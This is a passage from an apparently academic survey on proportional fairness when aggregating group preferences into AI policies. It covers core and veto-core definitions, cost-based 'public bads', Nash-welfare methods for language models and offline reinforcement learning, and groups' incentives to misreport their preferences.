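Any benchmark above the worst policy makes some returns negative, which can leave the usual core empty. In the fifth row, group 3 gains 0.3 over refusal if the policy always replies Y. It can claim a third of that, so it blocks any p above 0.2. Groups 1 and 2 still block any p below 2/3 by proposing always X. A core exists again, at p = 0.2, if groups can propose only policies that leave nobody below the benchmark, but this restriction itself strongly protects group 3.

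Benchmarks can also weaken other guarantees. *Random Assignment Under Bi-Valued Utilities* (2020) compares rules for assigning private items by lottery. When people value each item at either 1 or 0, maximum Nash welfare is envy-free and gives nobody a reason to lie. Nash bargaining from a disagreement point has neither property, and in one example a person raises their utility from 1/2 to 11/20 by lying.

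### Why the usual core fails for shared burdens

Sometimes zero has an obvious meaning, but it marks the best outcome rather than the worst. This happens when a decision distributes costs, as when a town chooses a landfill site or a utility chooses which districts lose power. Cookson and colleagues call these decisions public bads. A single lottery over alternatives imposes a cost cᵢ on each group i, and lower costs are better.

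Multiplying the costs does not give a sensible rule. Minimising the product can favour a policy that spares one group entirely, whatever it does to the others, while maximising it over all policies can put burdens on the people who mind them most. Simply reversing the inequality in the usual core also fails. In the one-request example, let groups 1 and 2 each bear a cost of 1 when the reply is Y, and group 3 a cost of 1 when it is X. Every policy then gives some group a positive cost, and that group can block it by proposing its favourite reply, for which its cost is zero even after scaling by |S|/n.

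With private chores, the core avoids this by making a dissenting coalition do all the chores itself. Its members would then bear far more than they do now, so the definition scales their costs down by |S|/n to make the two comparable. But a coalition cannot take on all the costs of a public decision. If group 3 proposes Y, groups 1 and 2 bear the cost. Cookson and colleagues conclude that the traditional definitions make no sense for public bads, and they propose two replacements.

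### Two replacement cores

The Bounded Externality Core limits the costs that a coalition's proposal may impose on outsiders. A coalition S blocks a lottery x if there are a lottery y and a number α ≥ 0 such that

- cᵢ(y) ≤ α · cᵢ(x) for everyone outside S;
- cᵢ(y) ≤ β · cᵢ(x) for everyone in S, where β = (n − (n−|S|)·α)/|S|;

with at least one strict inequality. The formula for β makes the multipliers average 1 over the whole population. If the proposal spares outsiders completely (α = 0), it may cost members up to n/|S| times what they bear now. With α = 1, the condition reduces to Pareto optimality.

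The Completion Core instead gives the coalition control of its proportional share of the probability, and the coalition assumes the worst about the rest. S blocks x if there is a lottery y such that, for every member i,

(|S|/n) · cᵢ(y) + (1 − |S|/n) · max cᵢ ≤ cᵢ(x),

again with one strict inequality, where max cᵢ is the highest cost that any alternative imposes on i.

These definitions give opposite answers in an example from the paper, which is the one-request problem written as costs:

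| | Cost of X | Cost of Y |
|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Group 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Group 3 | 1 | 0 |

Under the Completion Core, group 3 can count on a cost of at most 2/3, so it blocks any p above 2/3. Groups 1 and 2 can count on a cost of at most 1/3, so they block any p below 2/3. The only policy left is p = 2/3, as before.

Under the Bounded Externality Core, group 3 can block any p above 1/3 by proposing the policy "always X", which costs the others nothing and costs group 3 itself 1, less than three times its current cost. Groups 1 and 2 can likewise block any p below 1/3 by proposing "always Y". This leaves only p = 1/3, so the majority gets its preferred reply a third of the time. If k groups wanted X and one wanted Y, X would get a probability of only 1/(k+1). The probability of X therefore falls as more groups want it, which is the reverse of proportional representation.

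The Completion Core looks clearly better here, but it is weaker for private chores because, unlike the Bounded Externality Core, it does not imply the traditional core there. However, the Bounded Externality Core can be empty.

### When Lindahl equilibria are fair

For public goods, Lindahl's personalised prices always lead to the core. For burdens, each group must instead take on at least 1/n worth at its own prices, and it chooses the least painful way to do so. Cookson and colleagues prove that the resulting lotteries x are exactly those for which the average of cᵢ(y)/cᵢ(x) over all groups is at least 1 for every alternative lottery y, which is the condition for proportional fairness with the inequality reversed.

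That test alone is too easy to pass. If the policy always replies X, groups 1 and 2 have zero cost, and any move towards Y raises their costs by an infinite factor. Always replying Y passes for the same reason. The paper therefore concentrates on equilibria in which every group has some cost, called zero-respecting equilibria. All of these are in the Bounded Externality Core. In the example, the only one is p = 1/3, which has the same perverse treatment of majorities.

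Under a condition called axes-cutting, every group has an alternative that burdens only that group. A zero-respecting equilibrium then always exists, belongs to both replacement cores, and guarantees every group a cost no higher than 1/n of its maximum. The condition suits burdens that can fall on one group at a time, such as slower service when computing capacity runs short, but it rarely suits the content of shared replies. In the example, groups 1 and 2 have the same tastes, so no reply burdens group 1 without also burdening group 2.

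Outside the axes-cutting case, the paper proves that some reasonable requirements conflict. One is individual fair share, which caps each group's cost at

(1/n) · min cᵢ + (1 − 1/n) · max cᵢ.

A lottery that picks each group's favourite with probability 1/n always meets this cap, but no rule can guarantee the cap and also satisfy both weak symmetry and lower contraction consistency. Weak symmetry applies when there are n burdens, each imposing a cost of 1 on a different group and no cost on the others. It requires the rule to pick each burden with probability 1/n. Lower contraction consistency requires a rule to keep its chosen costs when the options get worse or fewer but those costs remain possible.

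The conflict appears with three groups and three such burdens, where symmetry gives each group an expected cost of 1/3. Two options then replace the three burdens. The first costs group 1 exactly 1 and the others nothing, and the second costs every group 1/3. Consistency requires the rule to pick the second option. This is the worst outcome for groups 2 and 3, but individual fair share entitles them to a cost of at most 2/9.

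If the rule must also not depend on the units in which groups measure costs, it conflicts with participation, the requirement that nobody loses by taking part. With only groups 1 and 3 present, symmetry gives X and Y equal probability. When group 2 joins, the axioms allow p to fall to 1/3, so joining raises group 2's expected cost from 1/2 to 2/3.

### Turning costs back into goods

Cookson and colleagues' remedy for the general case, Flipped-MNW, gives up lower contraction consistency. It converts each cost into a benefit,

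vᵢ(a) = max cᵢ − cᵢ(a),

and maximises the Nash welfare of these benefits. The result is always in the Completion Core. To see why, substitute the benefits into the blocking condition. The maximum costs cancel, leaving (|S|/n)·vᵢ(y) ≥ vᵢ(x), which is the ordinary core condition for goods. Flipped-MNW therefore also gives everyone their individual fair share, and it satisfies participation. For an MDP, the only extra work is to solve one planning problem per group to find its worst policy.

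The same algebra shows that the Completion Core is the ordinary core with each group's utility set to zero at its worst policy, so it is equally sensitive to replies that nobody wants. If the insult Z is twice as bad as X for group 3, and as bad as Y for groups 1 and 2, Flipped-MNW always selects X.

A similar problem appears in the paper's example of three people and two chores. The first chore costs them 1, 1 and 6, and the second costs them 5, 6 and 6. Under Flipped-MNW, their expected costs are 0.5, 1 and 5.4. The third person's 5.4 looks fairly good compared with the 12 they would bear by doing both chores, although a third of that maximum is only 4. The second and third people could legitimately object under the traditional core for chores. The paper leaves open whether any natural rule does well on both private chores and general public bads.

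### No fair share of a burden

The proportional share has a similar problem. Elkind, Neoh and Teh (2025), in *Not in My Backyard! Temporal Voting Over Public Chores*, study a local government that picks one project in each period, while residents say which projects they object to. For private chores, the standard share limits each of n people to 1/n of their worst possible total cost. The paper shows that this limit can be impossible to meet for public chores. Suppose there are three groups and three projects, and each group accepts only one project, different from the others'. Two groups object to every choice, so over time at least one group must object to at least two thirds of the choices, while the standard share would allow only one third.

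Elkind and colleagues leave open the search for a suitable replacement. Individual fair share is one candidate, and it allows exactly two thirds here. But with ten groups, it would let a group whose best outcome costs nothing suffer 90% of its worst possible cost. Cookson and colleagues themselves call it quite weak.

The zero point also affects how good an approximation looks. Elkind and colleagues compare an outcome that satisfies everyone in 95 periods out of 100 with one that satisfies everyone in 50. The second produces about half as much satisfaction but ten times as many objections. Someone who mainly fears the projects will probably care about the objections, so a guarantee of "half the optimum" means little unless we know whether it refers to satisfaction or objections.

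### Groups that mainly fear harm

Anyone who lets people vote against things has to decide whether avoiding a harm should count as a benefit. Kraiczy, Papasotiropoulos and colleagues (2025) mention in *Proportional Committee Elections with Positive and Negative Votes* that Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project asked about 1,000 Americans to approve, disapprove or abstain on principles for an AI system. In the paper's example, 100 voters fill ten seats. Sixty approve of the candidates in two blocs. The other forty disapprove of the first of these blocs and approve only of a third. Choosing by approvals minus disapprovals fills all ten seats from the second bloc, so the forty avoid the candidates they dislike but elect nobody they like.

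A group of 40 voters out of 100 would normally deserve four of ten seats. Kraiczy and colleagues develop two views of whether it still does when voters can also oppose candidates. On the first, keeping out a disliked candidate is worth as much as electing a favourite, and voters use up influence to do it. They may then waste influence on blocking candidates who had no chance anyway, much as group 3 lost its say by avoiding an insult nobody wanted to deliver. On the second, the right to representation is separate from the right to block. Opponents impose a "virtual tax" on a candidate, so supporters need more influence to elect that candidate, but the opponents keep their own claim to seats.

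The second view seems more suitable when groups mainly fear harm. A developer can first rule out replies that no group has a legitimate interest in, then choose the zero point and divide influence over the remaining replies. In the one-request example, ruling out Z brings the worst-policy benchmark back to p = 2/3.

For harms that some groups would accept, the developer can instead set a limit λᵢ on each group's expected cost:

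Σ d(s,a) · cᵢ(s,a) ≤ λᵢ, over all pairs (s,a).

This adds a linear condition on the occupancy measure, so the permitted policies still form a convex set and the developer can maximise Nash welfare over them as before. But the limits may be incompatible. In the example with three projects, no policy can keep every group's rate of objection below two thirds.

Minimising the largest cost does not require choosing limits in advance, but the result does not depend on how many groups are on each side. In the one-request example, p = 1/2 however many groups want X. Elkind and colleagues also prove that every rule that always minimises the largest cost sometimes rewards lying, since people gain by appearing worse off than they are.

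Strict limits on the harm to any one person can also raise total harm. Suppose a government chooses one of two projects in each of two periods. In both periods, one person objects to the first project and nine others object to the second. Choosing the first project twice produces two objections, both from the same person. If nobody may face more than one project they object to, the government has to choose each project once, which produces ten objections.

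## Core guarantees for text generators and learned policies

The core is defined in terms of each group's return, but nobody knows these returns for a language model. People can write down an opinion or choose between two replies, but they can't score every reply a model might give. Any core guarantee for a real system therefore depends on the proxy used for these returns.

### Text as a tree

Blair and Larson want a language model to write a consensus statement for several people who have each written down an opinion on some issue. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and each token depends on the text so far. The possible statements therefore form a tree. The root is the empty text, every branch adds a token, and a path that ends with a stop token is a complete statement. In MDP terms, a state is the text so far and an action is the next token.

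To find out what a statement is worth to person i, they prompt a language model with i's opinion and have it write in line with that view. Person i's utility from a statement X, made up of tokens a₁ to a_ℓ, is the probability that this personal model πᵢ would write exactly X:

uᵢ(X) = πᵢ(a₁) · πᵢ(a₂ | a₁) · … · πᵢ(a_ℓ | a₁, …, a_ℓ₋₁).

This also fixes the zero point. Utility is never negative, and zero means a statement that the person's model would never write.

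A base model keeps the tree finite by proposing only the B likeliest tokens at each step, up to a maximum length. The method then finds the lottery p over complete statements that maximises

Σᵢ log( Σ p(X) · uᵢ(X) ), with the inner sum over all statements X.

To generate text from this lottery one token at a time, the policy gives the next token a after the text s the probability

π(a|s) = (probability of all statements that begin with s and continue with a) / (probability of all statements that begin with s).

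Suppose the best lottery gives "Faith helps" a probability of 1/2, "Faith and time help" 1/6 and "Time helps" 1/3. The policy then starts with "Faith" two thirds of the time, and after "Faith" it continues with "helps" three quarters of the time. Blair and Larson prove that converting the lottery into next-word probabilities in this way reproduces it exactly. Because the lottery maximises Nash welfare, the text generator is in the core, at least before a text is drawn.

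### Searching for a blocking coalition

Blair and Larson check the theorem on a tree with three tokens per step and a depth of four, which makes 81 statements. They simulate people, each with a random preference vector. A polarisation parameter controls how strongly people prefer some tokens to others. At zero, people find all tokens equally good, and doubling the parameter squares the odds between any two tokens.

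A coalition of r people out of n can assign r/n of the probability to statements of its choice. For each policy and coalition, a linear program finds the largest factor by which the coalition can multiply every member's current utility at once. The coalition can block the policy if this factor is above 1.

The Nash policy stays at exactly 1 at every level of polarisation. This is the lowest possible value, since everyone together can always propose the policy already in place. A policy that picks all statements with equal probability becomes steadily easier to block as polarisation rises. The utilitarian policy, which always writes the statement with the highest total utility, becomes very easy to block. As preferences sharpen, anyone who favours a different statement gets almost nothing from this policy, so even a small probability of getting their favourite would be a huge improvement.

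The result for the Nash policy had to come out this way, so it mainly confirms that the program works. The other two results show that the core rules out policies a developer might choose. But they come from simulated people and 81 statements, so they are weak evidence of how often real opinions would produce a blocking coalition.

### The size of the tree

Even with only two candidate tokens per step, there are about 10¹⁵ possible statements of 50 tokens. Rewriting the program in terms of occupancy measures doesn't help, because that form saves variables when many paths lead to the same state, and only one path leads to each partial text. The small test tree, for example, has 120 state-action pairs but only 81 statements.

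Blair and Larson's remedy is to choose blocks of tokens instead of single tokens. With blocks of ten tokens and two candidates per block, a 50-token statement takes five choices, and the tree has 32 statements. The resulting lottery is in the core relative to those 32, so a coalition cannot object by proposing any other statement. The paper proves that the loss in Nash welfare has no upper limit, using a two-person example in which the blocks leave out the only statement both people value highly.

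They compare this restriction to an election, where voters judge the outcome against the candidates who ran. But here the base model determines the candidates. Blair and Larson criticise earlier methods for giving a language model this kind of control over the agenda, though their own method still gives the model some of it.

### Likelihood as a measure of welfare

The larger doubt is whether a person's utility is closely related to the probability that a model imitating them would write a given text. Blair and Larson test this on 42 people who each wrote an opinion on abortion and rated five statements from 1 to 5. They gave each opinion to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, and scored the statements by their average log-probability per token. The more of the opinion the model was given, the better its scores matched the person's ratings, but Blair and Larson call the correlation somewhat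 low even with the full text.

This experiment provides weaker evidence than the theorem requires. It tests a per-token average, but the theorem uses the product over all tokens. It also tests only how the model ranks the statements, while the Nash lottery depends on how much better one statement is than another.

The product exaggerates these differences as statements get longer. Suppose two people each have a favourite statement that the other's model would almost never generate. Each model gives every token of a compromise of the same length a probability 5% lower than that of the matching token in its own person's favourite. At 10 tokens, the compromise is worth 60% of a favourite to both people, and maximizing Nash welfare selects it. At 50 tokens, it is worth only 8%, and maximizing Nash welfare instead picks each favourite with probability one half. The switch happens at 14 tokens,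 and only because the statements are longer.

Likelihood also doesn't distinguish statements a person opposes from those they would just never make. A statement they find abhorrent and one about an unrelated subject both have a utility close to zero.

### One statement for everybody

When people need a single statement, Blair and Larson stop aiming for the core and look for the statement with the highest log-likelihood for the person who likes it least. They search the tree with either finite lookahead, which considers every continuation of a few tokens before choosing the next token, or beam search, which extends the few most promising partial texts in parallel.

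Their main comparison is with the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system from 2024 that drafts complete statements and refines them through critiques and votes. Each statement is scored by its perplexity under the model of the least satisfied person, where lower means a better fit. Over three issues, the average perplexity was 2.87 for beam search, 4.18 for lookahead, 6.35 for the best of four ordinary drafts, 9.67 for a version of the Habermas Machine running on the same Llama model, and 15.69 for the original system's statements.

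These numbers favour the search methods because beam search optimises the same quantity that the test measures, and because a different model, Chinchilla 70B, wrote the original Habermas statements. A second experiment, with statements written by Gemma 2 9B, is more informative. Gemma and Llama both score the statements, and GPT-4.1 ranks the six methods on behalf of each person. The last column gives each method's worst rank across people, averaged over runs.

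| Method | Perplexity (Gemma) | Perplexity (Llama) | Worst rank out of 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best of 50 drafts | 7.43 | 7.58 | 3.33 |
| Best of 10 drafts | 9.03 | 7.67 | 4.33 |
| Beam search | 7.84 | 10.16 | 5.07 |
| Best of 5 drafts | 9.75 | 7.67 | 5.33 |
| Habermas Machine | 17.11 | 12.48 | 5.40 |
| Finite lookahead | 8.01 | 8.49 | 5.80 |

Beam search beats the Habermas Machine on all three measures, but only narrowly on the judge's ranking, where lookahead loses to the Habermas Machine. Writing fifty drafts and keeping the best one beats everything else. None of these methods has a core guarantee, and Blair and Larson have no theoretical guarantees for single statements. Their tests of consensus statements on real opinions are therefore not evidence of how the Nash lottery would perform. They suggest treating the output as material for further discussion, not as a binding decision, which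 seems right.

### A core of decision shares

Caiata and colleagues consider only each agent's favourite actions, so they don't have to measure the strength of preferences. An agent's decision share is the total probability that the policy gives to those favourites. They replace returns with decision shares in the definition of the core and call the result the procedural core. Decision shares, like returns, are linear in the policy's probabilities, so the usual proof shows that a policy that maximises the product of decision shares is in the procedural core.

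They also prove that every policy in the procedural core meets their equal-say requirement, under which each agent assigns 1/n of the probability to its own favourites. Equivalently, for any coalition S, the actions that at least one member likes best have a combined probability of at least |S|/n.

Maximising ordinary Nash welfare can produce a policy outside the procedural core. In the paper's example, action A is worth 1 to agent 1 and 0 to agent 2, while action B is worth 0.99 to agent 1 and 1 to agent 2. Ordinary Nash welfare always selects B, for returns of 0.99 and 1. Agent 1 blocks this policy because its decision share is zero and it could claim one half by itself. The procedural core requires equal probabilities, which give returns of 0.995 and 0.5, so agent 1 gains 0.005 and agent 2 loses 0.5.

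This is a large loss for a say that agent 1 has almost no use for. The result is also unstable, because a 1% change in one reward moves the probability of B from one half to one. If agent 1 valued B at 1 instead of 0.99, B would be a favourite of both agents, and the product of decision shares would be largest when the policy always chose B. The procedural core can also select policies outside the ordinary core, because it never uses a compromise that is nobody's favourite, however much everyone likes it.

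When the rewards are unknown, an algorithm has to learn which actions are each agent's favourites. Caiata and colleagues' algorithm tries each action once, then estimates each agent's reward from each action, with a confidence interval. It treats an action as a possible favourite of an agent if its interval overlaps that of the action with the highest estimate for that agent, and it maximises the product of the agents' decision shares over these possible favourites. In round t, it picks a random action instead with probability t^(γ−1), where γ lies between 0 and 1, so that it keeps gathering data on every action.

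With high probability, the number of rounds in which the algorithm has the wrong list of favourites for some agent grows more slowly than the total number of rounds. But the bound depends heavily on the smallest gap between a favourite and any other action. At the paper's setting of γ = 0.7, halving this gap makes the relevant term about seven times as large. Near-ties such as 0.99 against 1 are therefore the slowest to learn, although equal say matters least to the agent in these cases.

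Giving agents equal say lowers total welfare only slightly on average. Over 7,776 simulated problems with two to ten agents, the procedurally fair policies achieved 97% of the highest possible total return. The ordinary Nash policies achieved nearly 100%, but could place only 82% of the agents' equal shares on their favourites. In a test using 50 people's rankings of four options, the procedurally fair policy achieved 90% of the maximum total and the Nash policy 99%.

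The second figure depends on rewards that the researchers assigned, with 0.9 for a person's first choice, 0.63 for the second, 0.37 for the third and 0.1 for the last. If people liked their second choices almost as much as their first, insisting on favourites would probably lose more reward. Averages also don't show who bears the loss. In the example with actions A and B, equal say reduces the total return by a quarter, and the whole loss falls on agent 2.

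### Nash welfare from a fixed dataset

Trying out actions on real users can be expensive or risky, so a developer may have to learn from records of past behaviour. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *FairDICE*, adapt the Nash welfare program to this situation. Their algorithm, also called FairDICE, looks for the occupancy measure d that maximises

Σᵢ log Jᵢ(d) − β · Σ d_D(s,a) · f( d(s,a) / d_D(s,a) ), with the second sum over all pairs (s,a).

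Here d_D(s,a) is how often the pair appears in the data, and f is a convex penalty that is zero when the policy visits the pair exactly as often as it appears in the data. The penalty is included because estimates become unreliable when a policy does things that are rare in the data. A larger β keeps the policy closer to the data.

The algorithm learns the ratio of d to d_D directly from samples, along with one number per objective. With logarithms, this number ends up as 1/Jᵢ, so an objective with a low return gets a high weight. Finding the right weights by trial and error would require training many policies, and without the penalty the weights wouldn't determine the policy. In the paper's two-action example, every policy has the same weighted total at the correct weights.

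FairDICE learned from 300 random walks in a gridworld with three goals, each counting towards a different objective. A policy that maximised the total return mostly went to the nearest goal. The Nash policy visited all three almost equally, and its total return was only 5% lower. On five simulated robots with two objectives each, such as speed and energy efficiency, FairDICE matched or beat earlier methods, even after the researchers searched 30 weightings for each of those methods. The objectives in these experiments don't represent groups of people, but the mathematics is the same.

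The program guarantees the core when β = 0, but the guarantee can fail when β is positive. In the two-action example, the first action gives objectives A and B rewards of 1 and 4, and the second gives them 3 and 1. Maximizing Nash welfare means choosing the first action 58% of the time. If that action makes up 70% of the data, the penalty raises this to 66%. The returns are then 1.68 and 2.98, which are still above the proportional shares of 1.5 and 2, and with two objectives that is enough for the core. But if the first action made up 90% of the data, the same formula would raise its probability to 84%. Objective A would then get only 1.32, below its share of 1.5, and could block the policy alone.

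So the penalty favours whoever the old policy served. A developer who uses logs from a biased system to correct its bias towards the majority has to choose β especially carefully.

Other learning methods pursue fairness with no connection to the core. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2026) trains one network to produce a set of policies for generalised Gini welfare, which sorts the returns from lowest to highest and gives the lower ones larger weights. When two groups want reply X and one wants Y, the core requires X two thirds of the time, whereas maximising generalised Gini welfare selects X either half the time or always, depending on the weights, except in a tie.

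### What comparisons can reveal

Most preference data for chatbots consist of comparisons between two replies, often with no record of which comparisons came from the same person. Halpern and colleagues explain why such data are not enough to compare replies by Nash welfare. Suppose one reply is worth 2 to everybody, and another is worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The totals are equal, but the first reply has higher Nash welfare. With one comparison per annotator, a population that is indifferent between two replies looks the same as one split evenly between strong opposite preferences, because each reply wins half the time. In the models they survey, two comparisons per annotator are enough under mild conditions, if the developer keeps each person's comparisons together.

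Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, ask what is possible with pooled comparisons alone. They group people by their favourite reply and want each reply's probability to reflect the size of its group. Even the group sizes are impossible to recover exactly, since different populations can produce the same comparisons, but the comparisons do set upper limits. People whose favourite is reply i prefer it in every comparison, so their share of the population cannot exceed i's worst result:

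uᵢ = the lowest fraction of people who prefer reply i to some other reply.

Their policy gives each reply a probability of uᵢ divided by the sum of all the u's.

Suppose 50% of people rank three replies A, C, B, 30% rank them B, C, A, and 20% rank them C, B, A. The limits are 0.5 for A, 0.3 for B and 0.5 for C, and the policy gives A and C 38% each and B 23%. C gets nearly twice the 20% share of the group that ranks it first, because most people rank it second and we cannot tell from pooled comparisons whether a reply is widely liked as a second choice or is people's favourite.

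The policy satisfies four axioms:

- Monotonicity: moving a reply up in someone's ranking never lowers its probability.
- Pareto efficiency: if everyone prefers one reply to another, it gets at least as much probability.
- Population-proportional alignment: each reply gets at least α times the share of people who like it best, for some α above zero that depends on the population.
- Population-bounded manipulability: a group with share w cannot raise its favourite's probability above (1+w)/2 by misreporting.

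The value of α is at least 1 divided by the sum of the u's, or 77% in the example, and a developer can compute this bound from the comparisons. With only two replies, it is always 100%. But with M replies, no method that uses only pooled comparisons can guarantee more than 2/M for every population, which is 20% for ten replies.

In a test on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films, a policy from standard reward-model training won 78% of the time against a random choice of film, but gave at least one group's favourite no probability. The proportional policy won only 60% of the time, but gave every group's favourite at least 49% of its proportional share. Results with a small language model were weaker. On questions about favourite colours, the worst-served group got 9% of its share under the proportional policy and none under direct preference optimisation, a common training method. When the groups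 preferred different styles of reply, the worst-served group got 50% of its share under the proportional policy and 38% under direct preference optimisation, with almost equal win rates.

Population-proportional alignment implies an approximate form of the procedural core. A coalition that makes up a fraction w of the population can distribute only probability w among its members' favourites. The policy already gives those favourites at least α·w in total, so no coalition can raise all its members' decision shares by more than a factor of 1/α.

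It doesn't imply anything similar for the ordinary core. When two equal groups have opposite favourites and share a second choice worth 0.8 to each, the policy gives each of the three replies a third of the probability. Each group then gets 0.6, so together they would block the policy by proposing the shared second choice, which gives them both 0.8. The Pareto efficiency axiom doesn't rule this out, because it compares single replies, not lotteries over them.

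### What a group gains by lying

Under standard training, a group can gain a lot by lying about its preferences. In an example from Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 30% of people rank three replies 1, 2, 3, 45% rank them 2, 1, 3, and 25% rank them 3, 1, 2. Training on honest comparisons, with no penalty for departing from the base model, yields a policy that always gives reply 1. If the 45% pretend to like reply 1 least, the policy always gives their favourite, reply 2.

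Their own method limits this kind of gain. In the example with replies A, B and C, the 30% who favour B can pretend to rank C last. This raises B's probability from 23% to 30%, which is B's fair share and the most this group could get for it by any lie. But the lie also takes probability away from C, their real second choice, and gives much of it to A, which they like least. The group benefits only if C is worth less than 37.5% as much to them as B, counting A as zero. In the film experiment, a single group that misreported its preferences raised its favourite's probability by 6 percentage points on average under standard training. Under a version of the proportional method that leans slightly towards majority favourites, the gain was less than 0.1 percentage points.

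Under Nash welfare, a person can sometimes gain by hiding that they also like a compromise. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem shows that every deterministic voting rule with three or more possible outcomes, apart from dictatorship, sometimes rewards lying. Policy aggregation plausibly has the same problem, and for rules meant to work in every MDP this follows from an older result. In an MDP with a single state, a policy is a lottery over actions. Aanund Hylland proved in 1980 that, with at least three actions, the only lottery rules that respect unanimous favourites and never reward lying are random dictatorships, which follow the wishes of one randomly drawn person.

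A random dictatorship also ignores such compromises, so no rule can guarantee both a core policy and honest reports in every MDP. Equal say is better at encouraging honest reports. If every agent has one favourite action, each agent controls only 1/n of the probability, and lying can only move that share to an action the agent likes less.

Computational difficulty does not always prevent voters from lying about their rankings. *Computing the proportional veto core* (2020) studies a rule that lets each coalition veto a share of the alternatives proportional to its size. A voter who knows everyone else's ranking and assumes ties go against them can find a profitable false ranking in polynomial time whenever one exists.

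One counterargument is that groups don't usually give a developer their reward functions directly. The developer learns them from comparisons, ratings or written opinions, so a group that wants to distort the result has to predict how its answers will affect the trained model. This makes precise lies harder, such as claiming just the right ratio between two replies, but crude lies remain easy because annotators can mark down the strongest rival in every comparison without coordinating or knowing anything about training.

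Written opinions make lying even easier. In Blair and Larson's method, a person who leaves out the compromises they would accept makes those compromises less likely under their personal model. Under Nash welfare, this kind of lie can benefit the person who tells it. With FairDICE, a group may not need to lie. If it can supply more of the logged behaviour, the penalty pulls the policy towards what the group wants, as when the first action's share of the data rose from 70% to 90%.

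## The proportional veto core over occupancy measures

The core compares returns by their ratios, so a developer has to know the zero point of each group's scale. The proportional veto core depends only on how each group ranks the policies. Each coalition may rule out a share of all policies equal to its share of the population, and the veto core is the set of policies that no coalition rules out.

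### Vetoes over a short list

The idea comes from committees with few options. In 1978 the economist Dennis Mueller suggested that each of n people make a proposal, add the status quo to the list, and then take turns striking out one option each until only one is left. Hervé Moulin extended the right of veto from individuals to coalitions in 1981. Kondratev and Ianovski (2024), in *Veto Core Consistent Preference Aggregation*, give his definition. With n voters and m alternatives, a coalition T can veto

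v(T) = ⌈m·|T|/n⌉ − 1

alternatives, the largest whole number below m·|T|/n. It blocks an alternative c if every member prefers every alternative in some set B to c, and B leaves out at most v(T) alternatives. The members could then veto everything outside B, including c, and all of them would be better off whatever happened next.

Suppose 60 people rank three alternatives a, b, c and 40 rank them b, c, a. The 40 can veto one alternative, because 3 · 0.4 = 1.2, and they all prefer b and c to a, so they block a, the majority's favourite. The 60 can also veto one, and they block c. To block b, they would need two alternatives that they all prefer to it, but they have only a. So b is the only alternative in the veto core. *Computing the proportional veto core* points out that this result is sensible if the alternatives are meeting times, since most people can presumably attend b. It is less sensible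 for choosing a president, because 60% of the public would then oppose the president's initiatives.

The conflict with popularity can be sharper. Kondratev and Ianovski give an example with five voters and six alternatives:

| Voter | Ranking, best to worst |
|---|---|
| 1 | c, b, d, e, a, f |
| 2 | c, b, f, a, d, e |
| 3 | c, f, d, e, a, b |
| 4 and 5 | b, f, a, d, e, c |

Each voter can veto one alternative, which rules out b, c, e and f. Together, voters 2, 4 and 5 can veto three alternatives, and they all prefer b, f and a to d, so they block d too. Only a is left, although nobody ranks it above third and a majority ranks c first. The rule suits decisions where avoiding an outcome that some people find unacceptable matters more than choosing a popular one, such as a treaty that countries can refuse to join.

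Moulin proved that the veto core is never empty. This result depends on requiring a coalition to agree on one set B. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (2025) shows why with three alternatives and two voters, one ranking them a, b, c and the other c, b, a. The first vetoes c and the second vetoes a. If they could also veto b together just because each prefers something to it, nothing would be left. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) cites Moulin's result that any guarantee of more than proportional veto power sometimes rules out every option.

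### Measuring policies by volume

An occupancy polytope contains infinitely many policies, so a group's veto power cannot be defined as a number of policies. Chaudhury, Murhekar and colleagues (2024) faced the same problem with organisations that train a shared model. In *Fair Federated Learning via the Proportional Veto Core*, they measured the volume of a set of models instead of counting its members. Alamdari and colleagues do the same for occupancy measures. If O is the polytope, a subset O′ contains a fraction vol(O′)/vol(O) of all policies, which is also the chance that a policy drawn uniformly from O falls in O′.

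Their definition includes a small tolerance ε, between 0 and 1/n. A coalition S blocks an occupancy measure d if every member prefers every point of some set O′ to d, and

vol(O′)/vol(O) ≥ 1 − |S|/n + ε.

The ε-proportional veto core consists of the points that no coalition blocks.

If a single group i cannot block d, the policies that i strictly prefers to d make up less than 1 − 1/n + ε of the volume. The rest, more than 1/n − ε of the volume, are no better for i than d. With three groups, each therefore ranks d at least as high as a fraction 1/3 − ε of all policies. Similarly, if a fraction α of the population has identical preferences, its members rank d at least as high as a fraction α − ε of all policies.

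Chaudhury and colleagues extend this to people who only roughly agree. A person's rank for a model is the fraction of models they like no better than that one. If any two members' ranks for the same model differ by at most δ, each member is guaranteed a rank of at least α − 2ε − 3δ. So when 90% of people agree to within 0.02, each of them is guaranteed a rank of at least 0.84 − 2ε.

Scaling a group's rewards by a positive constant, or shifting them, does not change the veto core. If we replace Jᵢ with a·Jᵢ + b, where a > 0, then Jᵢ(x) > Jᵢ(d) holds for exactly the same pairs of policies. The set of policies that each group prefers to any given d is therefore the same, and so is its volume. The veto core still depends on how much a group cares about one request compared with another, because these differences affect how the group ranks policies that randomise.

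### One request and a two-thirds majority

In the example where groups 1 and 2 want reply X and group 3 wants reply Y, a policy is a single number p, the probability of X, so volume is length. Groups 1 and 2 prefer every policy with a higher p, which is a fraction 1−p of all policies. Together they are two thirds of the population, so they block p when this fraction exceeds 1/3, which happens when p is below 2/3. Group 3 prefers every policy with a lower p, which is a fraction p of all policies, and it blocks p when this fraction exceeds 2/3. Only p = 2/3 remains, and it is also the only policy in the ordinary core.

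Adding 1 to all of group 3's rewards expanded the ordinary core to every p from 2/3 to 1, but it doesn't change the veto core. However, the two cores agree here only because the policies are spread evenly over the possible returns. In the chatbot whose first reply can invite a follow-up, the same majority gets X in about 59% of replies under the veto core and two thirds under Nash welfare.

With the tolerance ε, the veto core is every p strictly between 2/3 − ε and 2/3 + ε. Setting ε to zero would make the core empty, because at p = 2/3 both sides have exactly the volume they need to block. Requiring more than this volume to block would keep p = 2/3 in the core, but the core can still be empty when there are infinitely many alternatives. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (Chooi, Gölz et al., 2026) gives an example with an endless numbered list in which everybody prefers higher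 numbers, so everybody together blocks each alternative in favour of the next. This can't happen in an occupancy polytope, because it is closed and bounded. There, the tolerance is mainly useful for absorbing errors in estimating volumes.

### Cutting the polytope one group at a time

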